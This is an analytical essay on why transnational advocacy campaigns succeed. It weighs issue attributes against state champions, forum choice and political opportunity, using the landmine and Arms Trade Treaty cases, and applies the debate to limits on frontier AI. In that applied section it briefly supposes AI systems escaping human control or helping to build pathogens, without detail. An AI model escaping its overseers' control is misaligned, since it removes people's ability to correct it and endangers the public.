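# State champions and political opportunity as rival explanations of advocacy success

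## Issue-attribute theories of why campaigns succeed

A transnational advocacy campaign is a coordinated effort by organizations in several countries to change what governments or companies do. Such campaigns helped bring about the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines and the International Criminal Court. Many others, for causes that look about as serious, have won little, and political scientists have argued about the reasons since the 1990s. Issue-attribute theorists argue that a campaign's chances depend mainly on features of the problem, such as whether it injures people's bodies and how easily an outsider can tell who is to blame. Their rivals credit the political setting, especially governments that take up a cause and press it on other governments.

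The dispute matters for advocates of limits on frontier AI, meaning rules that would cap, pause or forbid some development of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They should work on how the public sees the danger if issue-attribute theory is right, but look for a government to champion those limits if the rival theory is.

A campaign is narrower than a movement. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of seven books on the subject, repeats a distinction between the two and a network: members of a network keep in informal contact across borders, members of a campaign coordinate their tactics, and a social movement brings large numbers of people out in protest. Nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) still feature prominently, but Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, also count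 law firms, businesses, academics, sympathetic politicians, and groups that use the same methods against liberal causes among the participants.

### Four kinds of success

Scholars who disagree about why campaigns succeed often mean different things by success. A campaign may get its issue onto the agenda, so that journalists, diplomats and large NGOs start to treat a condition as a problem that somebody ought to solve. It may get governments to adopt a treaty or a policy. It may persuade many states to join a treaty, which binds only its members. The states that matter most may still stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with the landmine treaty. Or it may get armies, police forces or firms to change their behavior, which can happen without joining anything and doesn't always follow from joining.

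The gap between winning a treaty and changing what governments do can be large. Price wonders whether treaties without the great powers are hollow victories, and describes a long argument over human rights treaties with little or no provision for enforcement. Defenders of these weak treaties think they establish norms that grow stronger later, while critics think governments learn from them not to take international law seriously.

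Issue-attribute theory is most plausible as an explanation of how issues reach agendas and win public sympathy, while theories about sponsoring governments mostly concern adoption. Photographs of injured children can put an issue on front pages, but they do not affect whether the conference that takes it up decides by majority vote or lets any one state block the result. Two scholars can therefore both be right about the same campaign, provided each makes clear which outcome they are explaining.

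### Keck and Sikkink's criteria

The standard statement of the theory comes from *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. They studied campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women, and observed that two kinds of issue appeared most often where networks had organized effectively. One is bodily harm to vulnerable individuals, especially where a short and clear causal chain assigns responsibility. The other is the denial of legal equality of opportunity. Keck and Sikkink did not call either feature necessary or sufficient. An issue can involve one without the other.

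Each feature helps a campaign overcome a different obstacle. A campaign has to move people who will never meet the victims and may share neither their religion nor their politics, and physical injury is easier to understand across those differences than most wrongs. In the passage that Price quotes, such issues touch beliefs or experiences that "transcend a specific cultural or political context". The victims' vulnerability or innocence counters the objection that they brought the harm on themselves. Keck and Sikkink noted that protests against the torture of political prisoners had done better than protests against the torture of common criminals, although both groups presumably suffer the same pain.

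A short causal chain lets a campaign identify who is responsible for a harm and could stop it. Activists managed to hold the World Bank responsible for the effects of projects it funded directly. They had much more trouble blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger in poor countries, because more decisions by more people lay between the Fund's actions and the hunger. The boycott of Nestlé over infant formula ended direct advertising to mothers, where the company's influence was plain. But it did not stop formula companies from donating supplies to hospitals, their best marketing tool, because the public assumed that doctors stood between the company and the patient.

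Issues of legal equality of opportunity need not involve physical harm. When a statute bars some people from voting or from a trade, the state has written the wrong into law, and repeal is an obvious remedy. Apartheid was a target of this kind. Keck and Sikkink pointed out that Brazil, where racial stratification was almost as severe but not required by law, had never drawn comparable concern.

Keck and Sikkink also attributed success to the density of the network and the vulnerability of the target. A dense network has many organizations with strong ties and a reliable flow of information. A vulnerable target wants something that outsiders can withhold or has made promises that its conduct contradicts. Price sorts all the factors under activists, targets and issues, and the books he reviews provide good evidence that targets matter. Even a campaign with ideal victims can fail if its target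 does not care about its reputation. Susan Burgerman's study of peace agreements in El Salvador and Guatemala concluded that an abusive government complies only if some part of its elite with authority over the armed forces cares about the country's reputation abroad. Keck and Sikkink found something similar for firms whose products depend on a good reputation.

A feature common among successful campaigns is weak evidence of why they succeeded unless it is rarer among failed ones. Price sees some merit in the complaint that research in this field neglected failures, but credits Keck and Sikkink with examining some.

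### Are the attributes found or made?

Infant male circumcision is an especially awkward case for the theory because human rights organizations have paid it little attention. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies why advocates pass over some issues, describes the case on the blog Duck of Minerva. Nearly three million baby boys are circumcised each year, often without anesthetic, and a movement of health workers, families and children's rights advocates has long opposed the practice. As its members describe it, the harm is bodily, no victim could be more innocent, and the causal chain is very short.

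Defenders of the theory can reply that circumcision lacks the crucial attribute because most people do not regard it as an injury. But the attribute then depends on how people view the practice, and campaigners work to change people's views. Price gives an example from Ann Marie Clark's history of Amnesty International. "Disappearances" had no name until Amnesty treated them as a distinct category of abuse. A family whose son the police had seized and then denied holding had previously suffered a private misfortune, but the new term made it a recognized kind of crime and implied a victim and a culprit.

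Keck and Sikkink partly held this position. They wrote that activists must convert an issue into a causal story, and they admired how skilfully networks find deliberate wrongdoing in structural problems. By campaigning against "violence against women", for example, activists single out the acts within a whole social order for which someone can be blamed. Price makes the same point against the related idea that norms succeed where they fit the local culture. He argues that activists partly make that culture, so the fit is partly an effect of their work.

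If skilled campaigners can give any issue a short causal chain, the theory can't predict which campaigns will succeed. A win can always be explained by the right frame and a loss by the wrong one, so no outcome could count against the theory. Treating the attributes as fixed avoids this circularity but risks wrong predictions. Price cites the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel, who predicted in a March 1999 article that Germany's culture would make it highly resistant to meaningful change in its citizenship policy for immigrants. Germany changed the policy that May.

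Still, part of the theory holds because framing has limits. The facts of an issue make some frames easier to use than others. A photographer can find someone who lost a limb to a landmine. An interest-rate decision may ruin more lives, but it leaves no victim whose injury can be readily traced to the central bank, and no slogan can supply one. Price thinks explanations based on issue attributes work best when comparing cases under similar conditions, such as several issues in one country. It would also help to score issues before the outcomes of their campaigns are known, since hindsight can make winning causes seem to have had sympathetic victims all along.

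### Gatekeepers

Clifford Bob, another political scientist, begins from the number of grievances that never reach an international audience at all. Bob (2006), in *Marketing Humanitarian Crises*, asks why the Tibetans had worldwide backing while the Uighurs, a Chinese minority of similar size facing similar threats, remained far less celebrated. The pair comes close to a controlled comparison: if the attributes are about equal, something else must account for the difference. (The Uighurs did become a major cause about a decade later, after China began to intern them on a mass scale. Believers in attributes may fairly count that for their side.)

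Bob (2009), in *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise*, emphasizes the role of a handful of powerful organizations. He divides the rise of a new right into four stages: an aggrieved group reframes its complaint as a rights claim, a gatekeeper adopts the claim, states accept or reject it, and someone puts it into practice at home. The gatekeepers are mainly large NGOs such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which turn many claimants away. They have staff, a reputation for accuracy and access to journalists and officials, so their decision to take up a cause gives it credibility with others.

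Bob thinks an organization's choice of which claims to support depends largely on "fit", meaning the match between a claim and the organization's mission, culture, tactics and structure. Internal politics also matter. Managers usually decide, with the organization's long-term interests in mind and little contact with the people asking for help. Junior staff who meet claimants often come to believe in them but have only indirect influence. Although female genital mutilation does severe bodily harm to girls, Amnesty questioned itself for a long time before campaigning against it, because the subject lay outside the kind of rights on which it had built its work.

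Human Rights Watch has published its own criteria, which Bob quotes from a 2001 statement. They include the severity of abuses, access to the country and to information about it, how much outsiders can influence the abusers, and the need for balance across political divides. Only severity is an attribute of the issue in Keck and Sikkink's sense. Openness to influence is an attribute of the target, and the other criteria reflect the organization's own constraints.

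Bob's largest example, the Dalits, once called Untouchables, is less decisive than it looks. By his figures they number 160 million in India and another 90 million elsewhere, and international human rights organizations long neglected them. But India's constitution abolished untouchability, so much of what Dalits suffer is social discrimination that persists despite the law. By Keck and Sikkink's second criterion, a campaign should be harder in that situation, as with Brazil.

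Weapons are a better test of these theories. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, observes that for every weapon campaigners have managed to ban since the early 1990s, at least one equivalent weapon has drawn no campaign, and attributes much of the difference to the choices of the best-connected organizations. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, soon became an example. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, specialists had been calling for a ban since 2004, but other advocates had virtually ignored them. Human Rights Watch took up the subject in 2012, and by April 2013 there was an international campaign. The weapons were as hypothetical as before, although drones had by then made them easier to picture. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2019), in *Targeting lethal weapons*, traces the choice further, to individual professionals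 who steer the disarmament agenda toward issues that suit their expertise and career ambitions. If so, whether a cause gets a campaign may depend partly on who happens to work at these organizations.

Gatekeepers may choose issues by their attributes, so the two explanations can both hold. E-International Relations' *Review* of Carpenter's later book, *"Lost" Causes*, lists features that raise an issue's chances of adoption, including an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator and a credible solution. If gatekeepers do choose this way, attributes would affect success through the judgment of a few managers rather than through public sympathy. That judgment may matter less now than when Bob wrote. Hall and colleagues describe digital organizations that launch campaigns quickly, measure which ones their members like and put pressure on national politicians directly. But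 in the 2018 collection *Transnational Advocacy Networks*, Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito report a network analysis in which long-established, well-funded organizations in rich countries still held a privileged position.

Bob offers the model as a framework and leaves the testing to others. It is strongest at explaining agendas. A gatekeeper's endorsement is not enough to produce a treaty, and Bob notes that governments did far more for the landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court than vote for them. He also faults other scholars for neglecting opponents, who campaign against new norms and are often well funded.

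### Frontier AI against the criteria

The fight over limits on frontier AI is unfinished, so researchers can score the issue's attributes before the outcome is known. The harm at issue is death on an enormous scale, for instance from a pathogen built with an AI model's help or from AI systems that escape human control.

An AI catastrophe would cause severe bodily harm, but that harm is hard to see because the deaths lie in the future and campaigners have no survivors to testify. A campaign can still succeed under these conditions. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before armies had put them into general use. But anyone can picture a soldier blinded by a laser, while people who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about what it would look like.

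The issue scores poorly on vulnerable victims because everybody is at risk, which leaves no distinct group that is especially innocent or helpless. The campaign has to ask people to fear for themselves, whereas the campaigns in most of Keck and Sikkink's cases relied on sympathy for someone else.

The first link in the causal chain is easy to identify, because only a few well-known companies train these models. The rest of the chain is long. In the pathogen case, a company trains a model, its safeguards fail, a terrorist exploits the failure, and public health defenses do not hold. The terrorist would come between the company and the victims, much as doctors came between the formula makers and mothers, and would presumably take most of the blame. Loss of control involves fewer people, so the developer is more directly responsible. But experts dispute whether it could happen at all, and no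 developer intends it. Overall, the issue scores low on this attribute.

Legal equality of opportunity does not apply. Discrimination by automated systems is closer to it, but the remedy is rules about fair decisions, which would not stop the most capable models from becoming more capable.

Keck and Sikkink's other conditions are mixed for AI campaigners. Companies that sell to the public have reputations to lose, but governments that expect wealth and military strength from AI have reasons to resist pressure. Campaigners also lack an older norm to build on. Price reports that rules against extrajudicial killing emerged quickly because they built on human rights standards that states had already accepted. No comparable standard exists against building very capable AI systems.

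The theory therefore predicts that a campaign for limits on AI will struggle if it argues from the risk of catastrophe. This already looks doubtful as a prediction about agendas, since governments have held summits on the dangers of frontier AI since 2023 without a catastrophe to prompt them. It could still hold for adoption. In that case, governments will legislate first on AI harms with identifiable victims, such as fake pornography of real women or chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves. They will agree to cap or forbid development only after a disaster with identifiable victims and a company to blame, or after campaigners find a way to present the issue as if there had been one. If several governments adopted binding limits on frontier AI without either, issue-attribute theory would have failed in this case.

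## State sponsors, forum choice and political opportunity

The main rival to issue-attribute theory starts from the fact that only governments can adopt a treaty. Its supporters explain success by a government that took up the cause, the forum and voting rule under which states negotiated it, and openings in the wider political setting. Separate groups of scholars developed these explanations, which can imply different outcomes for the same campaign. For example, a campaign may have a committed sponsor but a forum where it has no realistic chance, or a favorable moment that no government uses.

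### What governments and campaigners supply

A state champion, or sponsor, is a government that adopts a campaign's demand as its own, convenes other states, uses its money and standing to advance the demand, and persists despite opposition. Most well-known sponsors are middle powers, states with diplomatic weight but not the power to impose outcomes. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni pairs the landmine campaign with Canada, the campaign against cluster munitions with Norway, and the campaign for controls on arms transfers with the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom fits the middle-power category poorly because it has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council.

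Bolton and Nash (2010), in *The Role of Middle Power-NGO Coalitions in Global Policy*, use the cluster munitions campaign to describe a division of labor. Governments represent the coalition at conferences, provide funding and lend diplomatic support. NGOs do research on the ground, supply technical expertise, lobby other governments and generate publicity. NGOs need government partners because they can't vote for a treaty, even if they can draft one, and foreign ministers are unlikely to come to a conference just because an NGO invites them. Foreign ministries, in turn, rarely have staff surveying unexploded submunitions in other countries. The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, a history from the campaign's own research project, credits field studies by Human Rights Watch, Landmine Action, the Red Cross and others as an important basis for efforts to change government policy.

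Diplomatic support also makes it safer for other governments to take the same side. A small state that depends on a great power for aid or protection risks less by joining a position that Norway or Canada already holds than by opposing that power alone.

These coalitions have little military or economic power, so they have to persuade. Bolton and Nash think the coalitions do better when they reframe the debate, publicize credible data and shift the burden of proof, so that governments wanting to keep a weapon must show they can use it acceptably. Previously, critics had to show that governments could not. Much of this is the framing work that issue-attribute theorists describe, so someone who credits state sponsors can also think that framing helps.

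Bolton and Nash find that NGOs contribute most when they keep some independence from their donors, but some of those donors are the governments the NGOs work with. Bolton and Nash study a campaign that won, so their case can show how a coalition of NGOs and governments operates but not how often similar coalitions fail.

### Political opportunity

The political opportunity structure is the set of political conditions outside a campaign's control that make success more or less likely. Sociologists developed the idea to explain protest within a single country. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, traces its first explicit use to Peter Eisinger, who asked in 1973 why only some American cities had extensive riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s. Eisinger found riots most likely where city government was partly open to citizens and partly closed. Open governments offered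 people easier ways to complain, and closed ones suppressed protest before it could grow.

Later work broadened the idea of political opportunity. In 1982 Doug McAdam explained the rise of the American civil rights movement partly by the collapse of the cotton economy, Black migration to northern cities and a decline in lynchings, which made organizing less dangerous and Black votes more valuable. In 1986 Herbert Kitschelt compared antinuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and argued that activists worked within governments that let them in and confronted those that did not.

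Conditions that help people protest may not help them change policy. Meyer found that American campaigners against nuclear weapons reached their largest audiences when government policy was most hostile and official channels looked closed, which is also when they were least likely to get the policies they wanted. A large protest movement for limits on AI would therefore be poor evidence that a treaty was near.

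Kathryn Sikkink, whose work with Keck is the standard statement of issue-attribute theory, also helped bring the idea of political opportunity into the study of international politics. In *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition* (2005), she asks how open domestic and international institutions are to pressure from campaigners, which gives a grid with four cells.

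| | International institutions closed | International institutions open |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic institutions closed** | Little activism and few successes (monetary policy) | Activists seek foreign pressure on their own government (Chile and Pinochet) |
| **Domestic institutions open** | Activists defend domestic rules against international bodies (the World Trade Organization) | Activists work mainly at home and use foreign allies when needed (Argentina) |

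Monetary policy is closed to advocates at both the national and international levels because governments have deliberately insulated central banks from public pressure and the International Monetary Fund gives NGOs no formal way to take part. Issue-attribute theorists would also expect campaigns on interest rates to fail, so the case can't help choose between the two theories.

In Chile, an amnesty law kept victims of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship from seeking justice at home even after democracy returned. Activists took their case to a Spanish court that could hear international crimes, and the British police arrested Pinochet in London in 1998. Keck and Sikkink call this a boomerang, because the pressure goes abroad and comes back. Before Britain let Pinochet go home, Chile's Supreme Court decided that past disappearances were ongoing crimes, which the amnesty did not cover, and victims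 reopened hundreds of cases.

American opponents of the World Trade Organization faced the reverse problem. They already had influence at home, and they campaigned internationally because they feared that a distant body would overturn the labor and environmental laws they had won in Congress.

Argentina's activists had access at both levels. The Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo were looking for grandchildren whom the military regime had taken from murdered parents and often given to its allies. They persuaded their own government to press for a child's "right to identity" in the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Argentina's constitution makes such treaties part of domestic law, so the Grandmothers could rely on the new articles when they asked judges to order blood tests.

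Access to international institutions differs by issue as well as by country. Sikkink describes these institutions as fairly open on women's rights but closed on abortion, because the Vatican, some Muslim states and conservative Republican governments in Washington formed a coalition against it. Access also changes over time. Until 1970, UN procedures kept the Human Rights Commission from acting on most abuses in a particular country, and members could not name the country aloud. Human rights groups and allied states pushed for procedures that opened the commission to complaints. In that case campaigners helped create their own opportunity, which raises the same problem as their skill at making a causal chain look short.

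Sikkink's grid measures how far institutions let NGOs take part, but it leaves out whether states can veto decisions, which is important for treaty campaigns. A body can let NGOs attend, speak and circulate papers while giving every state a veto.

Attempts to ban landmines failed in the 1970s but succeeded two decades later, although mines injured people in the same way in both periods. Erickson's *Changing History* describes how a Red Cross meeting of experts in 1973 called for talks on restricting or even banning the weapons. Sweden and other small states wanted prohibitions but could not win broad support against the superpowers, and the treaty that followed in 1980 only restricted how armies used mines. Most of the world's governments later agreed to a ban through the Ottawa Process, which Canada led. Erickson credits the end of the Cold War, which left it unclear who would lead and what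 the main threats were, and gave smaller states room to act.

The comparison is good evidence against a theory that relies on attributes alone, but it is imperfect. Evidence of how many civilians the mines were hurting appeared only in the 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and as aid organizations reached affected areas. The harm was therefore easier to see by the time governments banned the mines.

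### Can political opportunity explain anything?

The standard objection to political opportunity is that the concept can be stretched to include any cause. Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, present this as a dilemma. If the term covers everything that affects people's chance to act together, the claim that movements arise when opportunities expand is close to true by definition, and no movement could count against it. If the term covers only a short list of political factors, the claim is testable but leaves out causes that plainly mattered.

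Goodwin and Jasper draw their evidence largely from supporters of political opportunity theory. McAdam had listed four factors: the openness of the political system, the stability of alignments among elites, the presence of elite allies, and the state's capacity and inclination to repress. Other contributors to the same book needed further factors, including the legitimacy of the state, the international environment and recent failed reforms. A study of the American movement against intervention in Central America even counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the movement was protesting against his policies. William Gamson and David Meyer had warned that the concept was turning into a "sponge", but Goodwin and Jasper point out that Gamson and Meyer's own list also covered nearly everything.

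Sidney Tarrow, one of the theorists under attack, replied in *Regress and Progress in the Study of Contentious Politics* that Goodwin and Jasper had drawn a caricature to defeat a rival school. His objection may be fair for the better historical studies, but the quantitative evidence for political opportunity is weak. Meyer lists eleven studies that tested opportunity against other explanations. Five supported it, four did not and two gave mixed results. In two of the supportive studies, the "opportunity" was a threat, nearly the opposite of an opening. The sociologist Koopmans complains that variables such as repression help movements in some studies and hurt them in others.

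Goodwin later had a team check a hundred books on movements for McAdam's four factors. The team found at least one factor in only 59. The test was rough because coders often disagreed and the sample included cultural movements such as hip-hop, which the theory was never meant to cover.

A researcher can avoid the circularity by choosing a definition before looking at the result. Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, want researchers to specify whether an opening is general or applies to one issue, which outcome it should affect, and how it is supposed to work. Meyer adds that researchers should look for missed opportunities, meaning favorable conditions that nobody used. Someone studying a treaty campaign would therefore record the forum's membership, its voting rule and the main states' positions before negotiations end, and would also include campaigns that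 had the same advantages and lost.

The objection applies to sponsors as well. McAdam's list includes "elite allies", and a government that supports a treaty is certainly one. But a treaty exists because governments supported it, so saying that a campaign won because governments were on its side explains nothing. A useful claim must be about what one or a few governments did early on, when others might still have refused to follow. Goodwin and Jasper also complain that opportunity theorists treat choices as fixed structures. That is a good reason to keep sponsorship separate from opportunity, because a government can decline to sponsor a cause, whereas the rules of a conference are part of the setting.

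### Consensus, majority vote and stand-alone processes

Forum choice is the decision about where states negotiate a demand, which determines the membership and voting rules. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes how these rules differ among bodies that work on disarmament. The Conference on Disarmament must work by consensus, the Disarmament Commission must make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance, and the General Assembly's First Committee can vote.

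The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty of 1980, also operates by consensus, but its parties may be less bound by that rule than they assume. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a brief from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, cites a 1995 opinion in which UN lawyers concluded that the CCW's review conference could choose another voting procedure. IFSH would keep consensus as the aim, with a majority vote as a fallback. States that value their veto have strong reason to resist the change.

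Unanimity is hard to reach among many states. If each of 128 states, about as many as belong to the CCW, independently has a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept is about 28%. With all 193 members of the United Nations, it falls to 14%. For an even chance of success among 128 states, each would need about a 99.5% chance of accepting. A two-thirds vote is far easier to win. Even if each of the 128 states had only a 75% chance of voting yes, the text would pass about 98% of the time.

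The assumption that states decide independently is unrealistic. Allies and regional groups often decide together. If the 128 states formed ten blocs, each with a 0.99 probability of accepting, consensus would succeed about 90% of the time. States also restrain themselves. *Breaking the Ice in the Conference on Disarmament* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that members would ordinarily use a veto very cautiously because others could block them in return. It adds that the consensus rule has nevertheless become a blunt instrument in the Conference.

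States' decisions also depart from independence in ways that make consensus harder. The states with most to lose from a text are much less likely than the average state to accept it, and one opponent is enough to block it. The same states also tend to object every time. If objections were independent from year to year, a conference that met annually with a 28% chance of success would have about an 80% chance of succeeding within five years. The Conference on Disarmament, by contrast, has produced no treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

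The calculation also treats the text as fixed, but negotiators can weaken it until nobody objects. A consensus forum can therefore produce agreements regularly and still give campaigners little of what they asked for, which a count of treaties would not show.

Under majority voting, objecting states cannot block a treaty's adoption, but they can decline to join it. Campaigners think this is right. Article 36, a British disarmament group, endorsed an NGO statement arguing that a state exercises its sovereignty by deciding whether to join a treaty, not by preventing the treaty from existing. Defenders of consensus reply that a treaty adopted over the objections of the states it most needs to restrain may not constrain any important state.

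Sponsors can go further by setting up a stand-alone treaty process, outside existing bodies and open to states that accept the aim in advance. The most determined opponents then either stay away or come without a veto. Human Rights Watch's *Alternative Processes for Negotiating a Killer Robots Treaty* (2022) blames the CCW's failures on consensus and on the lack of a common purpose and deadlines, both of which a stand-alone process can supply. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) cites the landmine and cluster munition treaties as successes of stand-alone processes, and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons as a success of a process that the General Assembly mandated. Human Rights Watch campaigns for these treaties and counts adoption as a success. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear treaty, so the choice of forum made adoption easier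 but did not bring in the states that would have to disarm.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty is one of the few cases that come close to isolating the effect of a voting rule, because governments considered the same text under two rules within a week. The treaty sets common standards for international transfers of conventional weapons and requires exporters to assess whether buyers might use them for serious abuses. UNODA (2013) dates the formal process to 2006, when the General Assembly asked governments for their views. A first negotiating conference failed in July 2012. According to Inter Press Service's *U.N. Greenlights Long-Awaited Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), the United States prevented consensus ahead of its presidential election. If the election influenced that decision, this was a case of political opportunity in a strict sense, because campaigners could not change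 the election date.

A final conference met in New York from 18 to 28 March 2013. On the last day its president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, proposed that delegates adopt the text. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. The United Nations' meeting record, *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty* (2013), notes that Iran complained that exporters would judge importers, and Syria that the text did not forbid arming rebel groups. All three also had other motives, as Kimball's *Arms Trade Treaty Moves to UN Assembly* shows: Iran and North Korea were under UN arms embargoes, and Syria's government needed weapons for a civil war.

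Delegates then argued about what consensus meant. Mexico suggested adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the United Nations had no real definition of the word and that an overwhelming majority was ready to accept the text. Nigeria, Japan and several Latin American states agreed. Syria read out a legal opinion that consensus meant the absence of formal objections, and Russia, which had not blocked the text, called Mexico's idea an unacceptable manipulation. Kenya, speaking for itself and eleven other states, including Britain, Norway and the United States, proposed sending the text to the General Assembly. Kimball reports that 90 countries had joined that effort by midnight.

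The Assembly voted on 2 April, five days after the conference failed. The United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’ to Arms Trade* (2013) records 154 votes in favor, 3 against and 23 abstentions. Angola and Cape Verde later said they had meant to vote yes. The three states that had blocked consensus at the conference voted against, and Russia, China and India abstained. About 98% of the 180 states counted supported the text or abstained, but under the conference's consensus rule three objections had been enough to block it.

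The harm that guns do and the length of the causal chain did not change in those five days, so issue-attribute theory cannot explain why the two results differed. The change of rule can explain it. For the rule to change, somebody had to take the text to the Assembly, and a core group, the handful of governments that steer a treaty process together, was ready to do so. Costa Rica introduced the resolution and also spoke for Argentina, Australia, Finland, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

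Negotiators had also spent two conferences trying to satisfy every state, so the text that won 154 votes was already a compromise. A text written for a majority vote from the start might have been stronger but attracted fewer votes. Some governments thought the vote itself did damage. Nicaragua, for example, argued that adopting the treaty without consensus would waste a chance to bring in everyone.

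### When attributes and sponsorship come apart

Most famous successes had both sympathetic victims and a government behind them, so they fit both theories. The informative cases have one without the other. If an issue has injured, innocent victims and an obvious culprit but no government sponsor, issue-attribute theorists should expect a treaty sooner or later. Their rivals should expect publicity, resolutions and perhaps a long series of meetings, but no binding agreement until a government takes charge.

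The two theories make different predictions about an issue that has remote or hypothetical victims and a long causal chain, but also a determined sponsor and a forum where nobody has a veto. Issue-attribute theory predicts that the sponsor will fail to attract enough states. The rival theory predicts a treaty, although the states with most at stake may stay out. Limits on frontier AI would be such a case if a sponsor appeared.

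A third combination can test the two parts of the rival theory against each other. When an issue has several committed sponsors but stays in a consensus forum with a determined opponent, sponsorship suggests that the campaign will succeed, while forum choice suggests that it will fail. The campaign on autonomous weapons has come close to this situation.

All these comparisons face a selection problem, because governments don't pick causes at random. They have many reasons for sponsoring a cause, but few ministers want to spend years on one that looks certain to lose, so they will prefer issues with public sympathy and weak opposition. Erickson observes that the great powers seemed disinclined to actively block the landmine treaty, partly because the mines had little strategic value. Canada might therefore deserve less credit for the treaty than it gets.

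Comparing the success rates of sponsored and unsponsored issues can make sponsorship look effective when it is not. In a hypothetical set of twenty issues, ten are easy, each with an 80% chance of a treaty, and ten are hard, each with a 10% chance. Sponsors have no effect on these chances. If governments sponsor eight of the easy issues and one of the hard ones, about 72% of the sponsored issues should succeed, against 23% of the others. An observer who compared only these rates would conclude that sponsorship tripled the chance of a treaty.

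An issue's attributes may also help it succeed by attracting a state sponsor. If Norway sponsored a ban on cluster munitions because bomblets had injured children, then those injuries helped bring about the treaty by prompting Norway's sponsorship. In that case both theories are partly right, and the dispute is about whether the campaign would have achieved as much without a sponsor.

Researchers can't test the two explanations by experiment, but they can look for governments that took up a cause when most observers expected it to fail, and for sponsored causes that did fail. They can follow one issue before and after a sponsor arrived. They can also check whether the sponsor did something no NGO could have done, such as moving the negotiations to another forum, and whether this plausibly changed the result. The landmine and arms trade cases meet this last test, which makes them stronger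 evidence for sponsorship than if they had merely had sponsors and won.

### A test of championship

Governments often praise a cause without doing much for it. The theory would be impossible to test if every friendly speech counted as sponsorship, or if only governments whose treaties succeeded counted as sponsors. The following test is therefore based on what a government did, regardless of the outcome.

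1. It names a specific limit. A call for responsible conduct does not count, because nobody could say whether a state had broken it.
2. It convenes other states to work on that limit, and doesn't merely attend meetings that others have called.
3. It recruits governments that had not already supported the limit.
4. It chooses a forum where the limit can pass, or changes the forum when a veto blocks the way.
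5. It persists after a great power objects, without dropping the limit to keep that power in the room.
6. It accepts the limit itself, in law or in a binding commitment.

A government that passes all six parts is a full champion, and one that passes two or three is a partial sponsor. Some parts may be untested. For example, if no great power has objected yet, nobody can know whether the government would persist, and a researcher should record that as unknown. The parts also differ in how much they demand. A country that has never made a weapon gives up almost nothing by renouncing it, so the sixth part is stronger evidence of a government's commitment when the limit would affect its own army or companies.

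## Landmines: Canada and the Ottawa Process

Canada's part in the landmine treaty of 1997 is the best-known example of a state champion. The case also allows a comparison between two decisions made sixteen months apart. In May 1996 a review conference of the CCW restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them, and in September 1997 delegates in Oslo adopted a total ban. The mines did the same harm to civilians on both dates, and by 1996, unlike in the 1970s, governments had ample evidence of it. Between the two decisions, the campaign gained a government willing to lead and a forum where no state had a veto.

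### The CCW review of 1995–96

The review conference first met in Vienna from 25 September to 13 October 1995. Delegates submitted about 48 amendments, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of States Parties to Conventional Weapons Convention* (1995). With two days left, the conference's president, Johan Molander of Sweden, combined the proposals into a single text and asked a small group to find consensus on it, but the group failed. The United Nations (1996) attributed the failure to the number of proposals, a shortage of time, and differences over technical terms, military needs and existing stocks. The same session adopted the ban on blinding lasers, so a consensus forum can ban a weapon if no army depends on it yet.

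After two more sessions in Geneva, the conference adopted new rules on 3 May 1996. The United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996) sets out the main ones. At least 90% of mines delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery, must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. Mines laid by hand outside marked areas must meet the same standard. Long-lived mines inside marked areas stayed legal.

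Governments could also postpone compliance for up to nine years. China, Pakistan and Russia, which were major users and exporters of mines that do not self-destruct, won this delay, according to an article republished by Global Policy Forum. The United States told the closing meeting that nine years seemed excessive, according to a United Nations record, but the delay remained.

Nearly half of the 51 states at the final session wanted a total ban. They could not get one under the consensus rule, and a two-thirds vote would also have failed because it would have required 34 states. Supporters of a ban therefore needed different participants as well as a different voting rule.

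### From Ottawa to Oslo

Foreign Minister André Ouellet had committed Canada to a ban in 1995. As the CCW conference closed, the Canadian delegation announced that it would host a meeting of states that supported a ban. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe what followed. They are well informed, since both attended the Oslo negotiations, but not neutral, since both worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wanted the ban.

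The participants met in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996 and agreed to seek a binding treaty as early as possible, but set no date. Ouellet's successor, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited all governments in his closing speech to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign one. The invitation surprised the governments present. Only about fifty governments had publicly endorsed a worldwide ban, and many observers thought the CCW's new rules were the strictest that states would accept. Christopher Kirkey explained in a talk at the Wilson Center that the United States supported eliminating the mines but would not accept a deadline.

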